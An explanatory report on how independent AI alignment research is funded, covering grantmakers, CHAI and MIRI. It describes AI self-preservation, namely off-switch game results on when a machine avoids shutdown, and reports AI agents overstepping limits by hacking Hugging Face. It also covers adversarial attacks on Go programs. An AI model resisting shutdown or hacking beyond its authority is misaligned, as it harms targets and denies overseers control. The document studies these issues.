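# Funding independent AI alignment research: CHAI, MIRI, the Alignment Research Center, small grants and company money

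## Who does alignment research outside the AI companies, and who pays for it?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including when those systems become very capable. This is difficult partly because developers train modern AI models instead of writing out their goals. They repeatedly adjust a model so that it scores better on tasks and in people's ratings, and the model takes on whatever behaviour earned the scores. That behaviour can differ from what the developers intended, sometimes in ways that show only once the model is in use.

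OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a public failure of this kind when a group of its AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models, over several days. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that OpenAI then brought in two outside organisations to investigate, one of them Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by philanthropic grants.

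### Who does the work

Much alignment research happens inside the frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Independent research is done by people who do not work for these companies, though they may still rely on them for money or access to models.

Some independent alignment researchers work in universities, typically in groups of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers led by a professor. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, is one such group and has drawn much of its money from philanthropy since it opened in 2016. Others work in nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, is the oldest nonprofit in the field and relied on gifts from individuals as it grew. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded in 2021, works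 on the theory of alignment. Its former evaluations team is now a separate organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Governments became involved later. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models and also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside researchers. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of grantmakers, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the project's backers, alongside philanthropic funds, so a government programme can include company money. Other researchers work alone without an employer, often on grants that last a few months.

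### How the money moves

The simplest way to fund research is a gift, where a donor sends money and asks for nothing specific in return. A project grant pays for one piece of work that the applicant has described in advance, usually with a budget and an end date. AI Forge, a programme of two US government research agencies, offers project grants to university teams, which apply by sending in abstracts. Each winner gets about $1.5 million for a year of work on problems such as interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model.

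General support is money that the recipient can spend as it chooses. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in general support in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Sums have grown since then, and in 2025 the same grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field. Research groups value general support because research plans fail, and a group with only project money has to go back to its funder before it can try something else.

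Under a contract, the payer buys a defined service, such as a test of a new model. The contract can also include terms on what the researcher may publish.

Companies often give compute credits, which are free or discounted use of computers or AI models, instead of cash. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits per grant. The credits work only on Tinker, the company's service for training models, and the research must concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. These dollar values depend on prices the suppliers set for their own products, and researchers cannot use the computing to pay living expenses such as rent.

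A university or other host usually keeps part of a researcher's grant for its running costs, known as overhead. The Foresight Institute, a small funder, capped overhead at 10% of the grant in its 2026 call for proposals. Some funders pay only institutions. Mercor, a company that sells AI developers the time of human experts, set up a $5 million safety fund in September 2026 that pays universities, nonprofits and certain small companies but not individuals. A researcher without a host can sometimes get such a grant through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages the money for the project.

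Any of these payments can create a conflict of interest, which is a tie, usually financial, that could bias a person's or an organisation's judgement. A researcher who tests a model while its maker pays her salary has one, even if it doesn't change her results. To avoid such conflicts, the Astralis Foundation, a grantmaker based in Britain and Sweden, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, a stricter rule than most funders have.

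### The main funders

The table lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety, with the totals Manifund had compiled by 1 November 2026. Manifund, itself a small funder, appears near the bottom.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker that mainly spends the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $409M | $1B |
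| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with more than a dozen donors | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant process for the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also of Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
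| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant process for several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes fast grants | about $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10M |
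| Manifund | Public platform for donations and regranting | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M |

Regranting, in the row for Manifund, means giving individuals a budget from which they make grants on their own judgement.

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals overstate the money reaching the field from these funders, because some dollars are counted twice. For example, Coefficient pays BlueDot, which pays individuals. The Tactical Opportunities Fund also passed $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, out of about $7 million that Manifund moved in that period. These overlaps are small relative to the totals and don't change the main pattern, which is that Coefficient accounts for over 70% of the 2025 column and more than half of the 2026 one.

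There are also fewer donors than the table suggests. Moskovitz's fortune backs the funder in the first row. He is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn is paying the other $34 million. Both are among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, so an applicant who approaches all three may be asking the same two people for money.

Many of the 2026 figures are estimates, and some are more reliable than others. SFF's figure comes from published recommendations, though SFF has already lowered the total by more than a million dollars. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since removed from its website. Schmidt Sciences has not published a total for its 2026 calls, so Manifund's compilers guessed one. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an extrapolation from the $130 million or more that it was finalising in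 June, and by November it had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

The largest 2025 figure, Coefficient's $409 million, could be too high or too low. It combines two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general, so some of the money has little to do with AI. But the list for its AI fund totals $324 million for 2025, less than the $351 million Coefficient says it committed that year to technical AI safety, security, and recruiting and training people, which suggests that some grants are missing from the list.

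Besides alignment research, the "AI safety" totals include policy work, computer security, training courses and conferences. Tallinn's stated priorities for SFF include liability laws and speed limits for AI development, and Macroscopic's include the welfare of AI systems. None of the funders reports a separate total for alignment research, so the share that goes to it is unknown and could be well under half. The table leaves out the AI companies' own alignment teams and government programmes like AI Forge.

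Research groups seldom get all their money from one source in the table. FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how AI systems fail under attack, among other things, described its funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The commitments it received in 2025 came mainly from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, a think tank) and the AI Safety Fund, which an association of frontier AI companies supports. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It said that having a variety of funders protects its independence, and losing one of five funders does less damage than losing the only one. But FAR.AI did not publish how much each funder gave, and if one gave most of the $30 million, the group depends on that funder more than the list suggests.

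### From two institutes to a billion dollars a year

In the 2000s a handful of individual donors paid for nearly all alignment research, most of it at the institute that became MIRI. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Spending roughly doubled each year, to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. By then more than 50 organisations had some programme in the area.

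Those early numbers are rough. They cover only groups that aimed to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) from superintelligent machines. For company teams, the Centre guessed how much time each researcher spent on safety and multiplied it by a cost of $300,000 per person. It also warned that spending can be a misleading measure of research, because several leading researchers had just moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and such a move could raise a researcher's cost about tenfold without a matching rise in output. Today's much larger totals have the same problem, since part of the new money goes to higher salaries.

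The first dedicated grant round came in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, invited research proposals with money from Elon Musk. The round also brought in Open Philanthropy, later the field's dominant funder, which recommended $1,186,000 to help pay for the proposals. Open Philanthropy had begun as a joint project of GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. By 2018 it was paying for annual fellowships in AI, and in 2019 CSET, a policy think tank, opened with $55 million from Open Philanthropy over five years, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. That grant was about eight times what the whole field had spent in 2016.

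For a few months in 2022, the field seemed to have a second very large funder. The FTX Future Fund opened that February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By the middle of the year it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including about $20 million for AI. It moved fast partly because it gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each to give out as grants, and its staff usually checked their choices within three days.

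The Future Fund's entire team resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, as Fortune (2022) reported. The team wrote of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The bankruptcy process also required many recipients to return money they had received in the three months before the filing.

The steep rise came three years later. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

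Individual grants have grown accordingly. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that plans to do large-scale alignment research. Redwood is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, $68 million over three. Decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

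But these are commitments, so Redwood's $70 million counts when Coefficient promises it, not when Redwood spends it. Some of the billion will pay for work in 2027 and 2028, so research done in 2026 will have cost much less than the full amount. Outsiders cannot yet check the total. Coefficient's public lists showed about $287 million for 2026 by the autumn, which is less than it says it committed in August, and they did not include the Resolution or Redwood grants.

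Coefficient says it is hurrying mainly because its staff think that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years, and because they expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be ready for them. It has begun to attract such donors itself. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a philanthropy centre at Stanford University, that Coefficient directed more than $200 million in 2025 from people other than her and Moskovitz. That was about a fifth of its giving across all causes, which passed $1 billion that year according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Global health has gained as well as AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced new money that brings Coefficient's commitments to GiveWell's choices in that field to $4.5 billion over three years.

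The amount of new money depends heavily on the stock market. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects fortunes made in AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to all American philanthropy, but as Stan noted, that projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Anthropic has since done so. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) considered the opposite case, in which the frontier AI companies lose about 80% of their value within two years. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI, so that a crash would hurt the field's established donors as well as the new ones. One commenter on Chen's draft cited an AI model's estimate that such a fall had a 10% chance of happening, but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety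 would be much less valuable if AI had stalled.

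## What does CHAI at Berkeley do, and who funds it?

Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded CHAI as part of the university's computer science department. CHAI's *Our Research* describes the center's aim as "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles". CHAI's researchers look for designs they can mathematically prove are safe, because a system that has passed every test may still fail in a situation nobody tried.

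In September 2026, CHAI's *Our People* page listed ten faculty members, seven research fellows and 21 graduate students. Russell advised at least 12 of the students. About half the faculty work at other universities, including Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. The actual number of people may be lower, since some entries are years old.

One CHAI intern has recently been measuring how well AI agents hand over control when they would otherwise fail. Another joined the postdoc Ben Plaut to work on learning algorithms for situations where a mistake is irreversible, and a third has been building a tracker of AI policy. In *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, Russell (2023) counted 32 papers by CHAI's students in the year to April 2023. CHAI also holds an annual workshop, and it invited about 250 people to the tenth, in June 2026. The topics ranged from safeguards for language models to AI ethics (CHAI,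 *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026).

### The assistance game

Designers usually give an AI system a fixed goal, such as a score to maximise. If they leave something out of the goal, nothing makes the system take it into account. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, and his advisers Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan proposed an alternative in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers now usually call this alternative the assistance game.

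The game has two players, a person and a machine, who share one payoff. The payoff depends on what the person wants, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and updates those probabilities as it watches the person act. Suppose a kitchen robot starts with equal probabilities that its owner wants tea or coffee. The owner reaches for the coffee beans, so the robot raises the probability of coffee and fetches the grinder. Its goal is still to get the owner what the owner wants, whereas a robot that simply copied the inferred goal might try to get coffee for itself.

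Because the person and the robot share the same reward, the person also has a reason to teach. The owner might hold up the beans for the robot to see, which helps only if the robot is watching. CHAI says this kind of cooperative teaching is probably much faster than learning by observation alone.

The mathematics is hard to apply to real people. Early solutions assumed that both players were perfectly rational and could agree on a strategy in advance. Jaime Fernandez Fisac, then a doctoral student at CHAI, and several colleagues replaced these assumptions with models from cognitive science, in which the person tries to teach the robot and the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching. Their results suggested that such robots collaborate more competently.

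For years researchers solved assistance games only in small, simple settings. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger one in the building game Minecraft. Their assistant had to help a player build a structure while working out which of more than 10^400 possible structures the player had in mind. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard trial-and-error methods, and people who played with it needed fewer actions to finish. This shows that the approach can handle a huge number of possible goals. But a building plan is far simpler than most of what people want from an AI system, and the player can see at once when the assistant misplaces a block.

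### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and his advisers asked whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason.

In their game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to let it go ahead or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its three options then have these average values:

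- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting for the person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

The robot does best by waiting. The gap of 4 between waiting and acting is what the person's knowledge is worth to it.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. If U is the unknown value of the action to the person, acting is worth the average of U, written E[U]. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], since the person replaces every negative outcome with zero. That is never less than E[U] or 0, and it is greater than both whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

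The result relies on four assumptions: the robot cares only about the person's payoff, waiting doesn't reduce that payoff, the person judges correctly, and the robot remains uncertain. Small departures from these assumptions matter little in this example. The robot would still wait if doing so reduced the payoff by less than 4.

Mistakes by the person matter more. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which falls below the 2 from acting once e passes 0.4, the robot's own chance of doing harm if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, waiting is worth more than acting only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

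This becomes a problem as the robot grows more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8, while waiting for a person who is wrong 2% of the time is worth 9.7, so the robot acts without asking.

### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls a version of this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it can about what people want, their attempt to switch it off gives it no new information, so it has no reason to comply. A machine that has correctly learned what people want will do no harm by acting on it, which is the usual reply, but people need an off switch mainly for machines that have learned the wrong thing.

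Ryan Carey examined that case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), which takes "CIRL" from the initials of the 2016 paper's title. In Carey's examples, programmers make an error in the range of goals that the machine considers possible, which removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the range leaves out what people really want, the machine can't learn it by watching them. Carey argued for machines that shut down on command even if most of their design is faulty, for instance because one small, carefully checked part works.

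CHAI's researchers have also studied what happens when the assumptions fail. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out what they really want can serve them better than one that obeys every order. But the robot does worse when its model leaves out something people care about. The researchers studied how a robot might detect such gaps, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

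In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), CHAI intern Andrew Garber and several colleagues dropped the assumption that the person knows as much as the machine. They found that a machine with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even if it wants exactly what the person wants and the person is perfectly rational. For example, a person who sees only part of the situation might stop an action that the machine knows to be safe. This is more troubling than the findings about human error, because advanced AI systems will often know things their users don't.

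The off-switch game therefore gives a reason to make machines uncertain about what people want, but it doesn't guarantee that they will let people switch them off. It also doesn't apply directly to today's language models, which have no explicit list of things people might want with a probability for each.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

CHAI's best-known experiment tested whether a system that performs superbly on average can still fail badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, attacked KataGo, a freely available program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

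The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, and it was rewarded only for winning. It didn't need to become good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it easily.

An early version won through a technicality in the scoring rules, which some Go players dismissed as a trick. The later version won by capturing stones. It places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a large ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late, and loses all the stones in the ring.

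This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Letting KataGo search longer helped only a little. When it searched ten million positions for each move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The trick, which Russell called "a silly strategy that no human would fall for", was also simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

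KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. That made the original adversary much less effective, but the researchers found that further training let an adversary beat the updated program too. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

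Go should be an easy case for a defender, since the rules are fixed and a program can practise against itself millions of times. But these attackers had unlimited practice games and access to KataGo's network, which someone attacking a company's private model would usually lack. The results support CHAI's view that good average performance is weak evidence of safety. They don't show that its preferred alternative, provably safe design, would work for systems as large as today's models.

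### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid to launch CHAI. Its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, so the grant covered only part of what he planned.

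Russell's other funding was much smaller: about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of that was already committed, and Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because competition was stiff and an answer was months away.

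Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to build a research field. It expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and to let those already in the field spend more time on it. It also expected a well-funded group at a major university to help establish the subject as a normal part of computer science. Its staff had been studying how philanthropists build new fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centres.

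The other reason was Russell, whose reputation and skill as a communicator the grantmaker valued. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI. It was still unsure how the centre would turn out, and put a 50% chance on CHAI both spending at least $2 million a year within two years and having a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers.

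Open Philanthropy later added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. It then renewed the original grant with $11,955,246 over five years so that CHAI could expand its research and student training. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the renewal to January 2021. The renewal came to about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual amount of the first grant, and brought the total for the three grants to $17.7 million.

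The five-year renewal ended around the start of 2026, and it is unclear who has paid for most of CHAI's work since then. In 2023 Russell described its income as gifts from "independent donors" who share its aims. CHAI may still be spending the 2021 grant, since funders often give universities extra time and Open Philanthropy revised the amount as late as April 2024. Jaan Tallinn is a less likely source, because CHAI doesn't appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), although that list leaves out some recommendations.

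Some of CHAI's people bring their own funding. Laidlaw has held a fellowship from the US Department of Defense, and Karim Abdel Sadek, who began a doctorate in 2025, has one for research on cooperative AI. Open Philanthropy has also funded individual Berkeley laboratories whose professors belong to CHAI or work with it. It gave $775,000 to Dragan's laboratory, which studies how robots and people interact, and $2,587,634 over three years to buy computing for the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, a CHAI affiliate. These grants don't pay for CHAI itself, but they allow its members' work to continue even if its central budget shrinks.

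### How a charity buys what the university can't buy quickly

Universities can be slow to spend the money they hold. Hiring someone for a few weeks may take longer than the job itself, and staff who arrange events work only during office hours. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that gives free help to university research groups, exists partly to get around these problems. Andrew Critch, who has also been a research scientist at CHAI, founded it in 2017.

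In a grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI (2017) described two jobs it had already done for CHAI. It hired an event coordinator for CHAI's first conference, which was held at short notice and outside working hours, when no university staff were available. It also lent CHAI a web developer while CHAI tried to hire one through Berkeley. Until then a student, Smitha Milli, had been looking after the website.

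BERI argued that it could do such things because it was small and had few restrictions on its spending. It could try out several contractors on short projects, typically for two months, and keep the best. It could also pay for work that does little for an academic's career, such as turning a theoretical algorithm into usable software. It planned to hire machine learning engineers, programmers, an illustrator and someone to format papers. By 2023 BERI also offered to buy equipment, software and food, and to give researchers a taxi account.

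In its 2017 proposal, BERI asked for $403,890 over a year and a half: $241,400 for contractors to work for CHAI and the rest for BERI's operations. Open Philanthropy granted the full amount that July. In January 2019 it added $250,000 for research engineers, because conversations with professors and students had convinced its staff that CHAI could make more progress with engineering help. A further grant of $705,000 over two years included a year's pay for machine learning researchers employed by BERI. Another grant of $500,000 over two years paid for stipends, software and computing for CHAI's interns.

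These four grants come to about $1.9 million, roughly a tenth as much as Open Philanthropy gave CHAI through the university. Counting only the university grants therefore underestimates how much CHAI has received from Open Philanthropy. BERI also employs some of CHAI's staff, including Russell's executive assistant.

BERI's help seems to make a difference, though the evidence comes from the people who receive it. In January 2022 BERI sent an anonymous survey to 58 people at the university groups it worked with, and 28 replied. They reported that 35% of the projects BERI helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have gone more slowly or taken more of their time. BERI mostly surveyed people it had helped recently, and those pleased with the free service may have been more likely to reply.

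The entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective philanthropy, reports that by July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $1.6 million from SFF. Critch has also supported SFF's work, so he had ties to CHAI, to BERI, which helped CHAI, and to SFF, which helped fund BERI.

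### Where CHAI's people go

Open Philanthropy hoped that CHAI would draw researchers into AI safety, and the careers of its former students suggest that it did. Rohin Shah began a doctorate at Berkeley on software that writes programs, became convinced that AI safety was important and moved to CHAI in the fourth year. Shah later worked on safety at Google DeepMind. Such a switch would have been harder without a group on campus working on safety, though some of CHAI's students would surely have entered the field anyway.

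CHAI lists 15 former doctoral students among its alumni. Five work at AI safety nonprofits, including Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Another five work at large AI companies (two at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Meta). Three are professors, including Hadfield-Menell at MIT, and two work at smaller companies. The list is incomplete. It omits Scott Emmons, another of Russell's former students, who appears elsewhere on the page and also works at Google DeepMind.

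Some of CHAI's professors have also worked for companies. Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, when CHAI was starting up, and joined Amazon in 2024 with other founders of the robotics company Covariant. Dragan took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind the same year. Satinder Singh Baveja, a professor at Michigan, has also worked for DeepMind. CHAI's page mentions Abbeel's time at OpenAI but none of the other jobs.

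Such ties are common among computer scientists at leading universities, and they don't mean that a company pays for CHAI. They can still affect its research. For instance, CHAI relies on philanthropy, but Dragan, an author of its 2025 Minecraft paper, held a senior post at a frontier AI company.

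## What does MIRI do, and who funds it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) now works mainly to persuade governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and MIRI acknowledges that they at first wanted to speed up the development of such AI. By 2001 the institute was writing about how hard it would be to give such machines the right values. For the next decade it mostly wrote about the danger and helped run a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research, much of it mathematical, which was its focus for most of the 2010s.

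### Mathematics for an ideal reasoner

MIRI's researchers argued in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A superintelligent machine would therefore, by default, have reason to take resources people are using, even without a human-like desire for power.

The researchers thought they first had to understand how an ideal reasoner should think and act in order to prevent this. Standard theories describe an agent outside its world, like a chess player outside the board, but a real machine is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and may have to reason about itself. MIRI called the study of such problems "agent foundations".

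Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that the purpose of this work was "deconfusion", which means helping people think about a subject without talking nonsense. He cited Yudkowsky's comparison with a world that tries to land on the Moon before it has calculus or Newton's mechanics. On this view, a result can be good without showing how to build a safe machine.

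### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result is about beliefs in mathematics. Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to give every provable statement a probability of 1. No real machine can do that, because finding proofs takes time. Yet a machine deciding whether to run a complicated program needs sensible probabilities for what the program will do before it has worked that out.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a standard for beliefs about mathematical statements, based on an imaginary market. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 means the reasoner thinks the statement is 30% likely to be true. A separate program proves theorems one after another, which gradually settles which shares pay.

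The traders are computer programs that buy or sell shares based on the prices. They must be efficient, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. On any day, a trader's total winnings have one possible value for each way the open statements could still turn out, given the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but can rise without limit as the days go on. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

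For each whole number n, there is a statement "digit number 10^n of π is a 7". If a tenth of these statements are true, no efficient program can predict which, and the reasoner keeps pricing them at $0.30, a trader can profit by selling one share in each. It would collect 30 cents a share and pay out $1 on a tenth of them, for an average profit of 20 cents a share, or about $200 after a thousand bets. It could limit its possible losses by waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones. Its profits would then grow forever, so a logical inductor cannot keep the price at $0.30. If the price stayed at $0.05, another trader could make unlimited profits by buying, so the price must approach $0.10.

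For the same reason, a logical inductor learns patterns before it can prove them. If a fast program can list statements that are all provable, their prices must approach $1, even if finding the proofs takes far longer than writing the list. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying everything on the list at a discount.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computer program can meet the standard. Their algorithm includes more and more of the possible traders over time, gives each a limited budget, and combines their orders into those of one large trader. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, however the open statements turn out. For example, if the combined trader would buy a share at any price below $1, the algorithm sets the price at about $1, where buying brings no profit. Suitable prices always exist because the rules require traders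 to change their orders smoothly as prices change.

This showed that a method of this kind was possible. But the algorithm needs far more computing power than a real machine could supply, and its guarantee applies only in the long run, so early prices can be badly wrong. The result also leaves much of alignment unaddressed, because a machine with excellent beliefs about mathematics could still pursue a harmful goal. Soares called logical induction an interesting hint about how real AI systems might reason and wrote that machine learning researchers had no practical use for it.

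### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to judge when it considered a grant in 2016, so it organised an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five recent results, four of them written up as papers. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided the papers between them. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, and Olah and Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also hired seven professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, and one staff member spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda.

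The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper on computer-checked proofs stood out. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together matched what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. AI has since advanced through deep learning, which supports their judgement.

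The review had weaknesses. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not MIRI had made progress. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly because Christiano had collaborated with longer-serving staff. Logical induction, which MIRI considered its most impressive recent result, got no outside review because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential.

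Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI was spending about $2 million a year, so this would have raised its budget by about three-quarters. After the review, Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could defend any figure from zero to $1.5 million. They chose $500,000 for one year because it best signalled their mixed opinion. The grant was still the largest MIRI had received (MIRI, 2016).

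The staff listed several reasons for giving MIRI any money. They might have misjudged its research, which conventional funders were unlikely to support, and MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail when few others were interested. But they also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject.

A year later Open Philanthropy changed its assessment, largely because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation, whom it did not name, had reviewed logical induction very favourably. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes the new grant of $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The advisers as a group remained sceptical, but the staff now thought it more plausible that the research could prove extremely valuable. They also worried less about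 seeming to endorse MIRI, since they had by then made several other grants in the field.

A committee handled the next two awards. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records $2,652,500 over two years. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave $7,703,750, an amount the committee set by combining its members' judgements. According to MIRI (2020), that grant and the rest of the 2019 money were to cover roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for two years. The four awards total $14.6 million.

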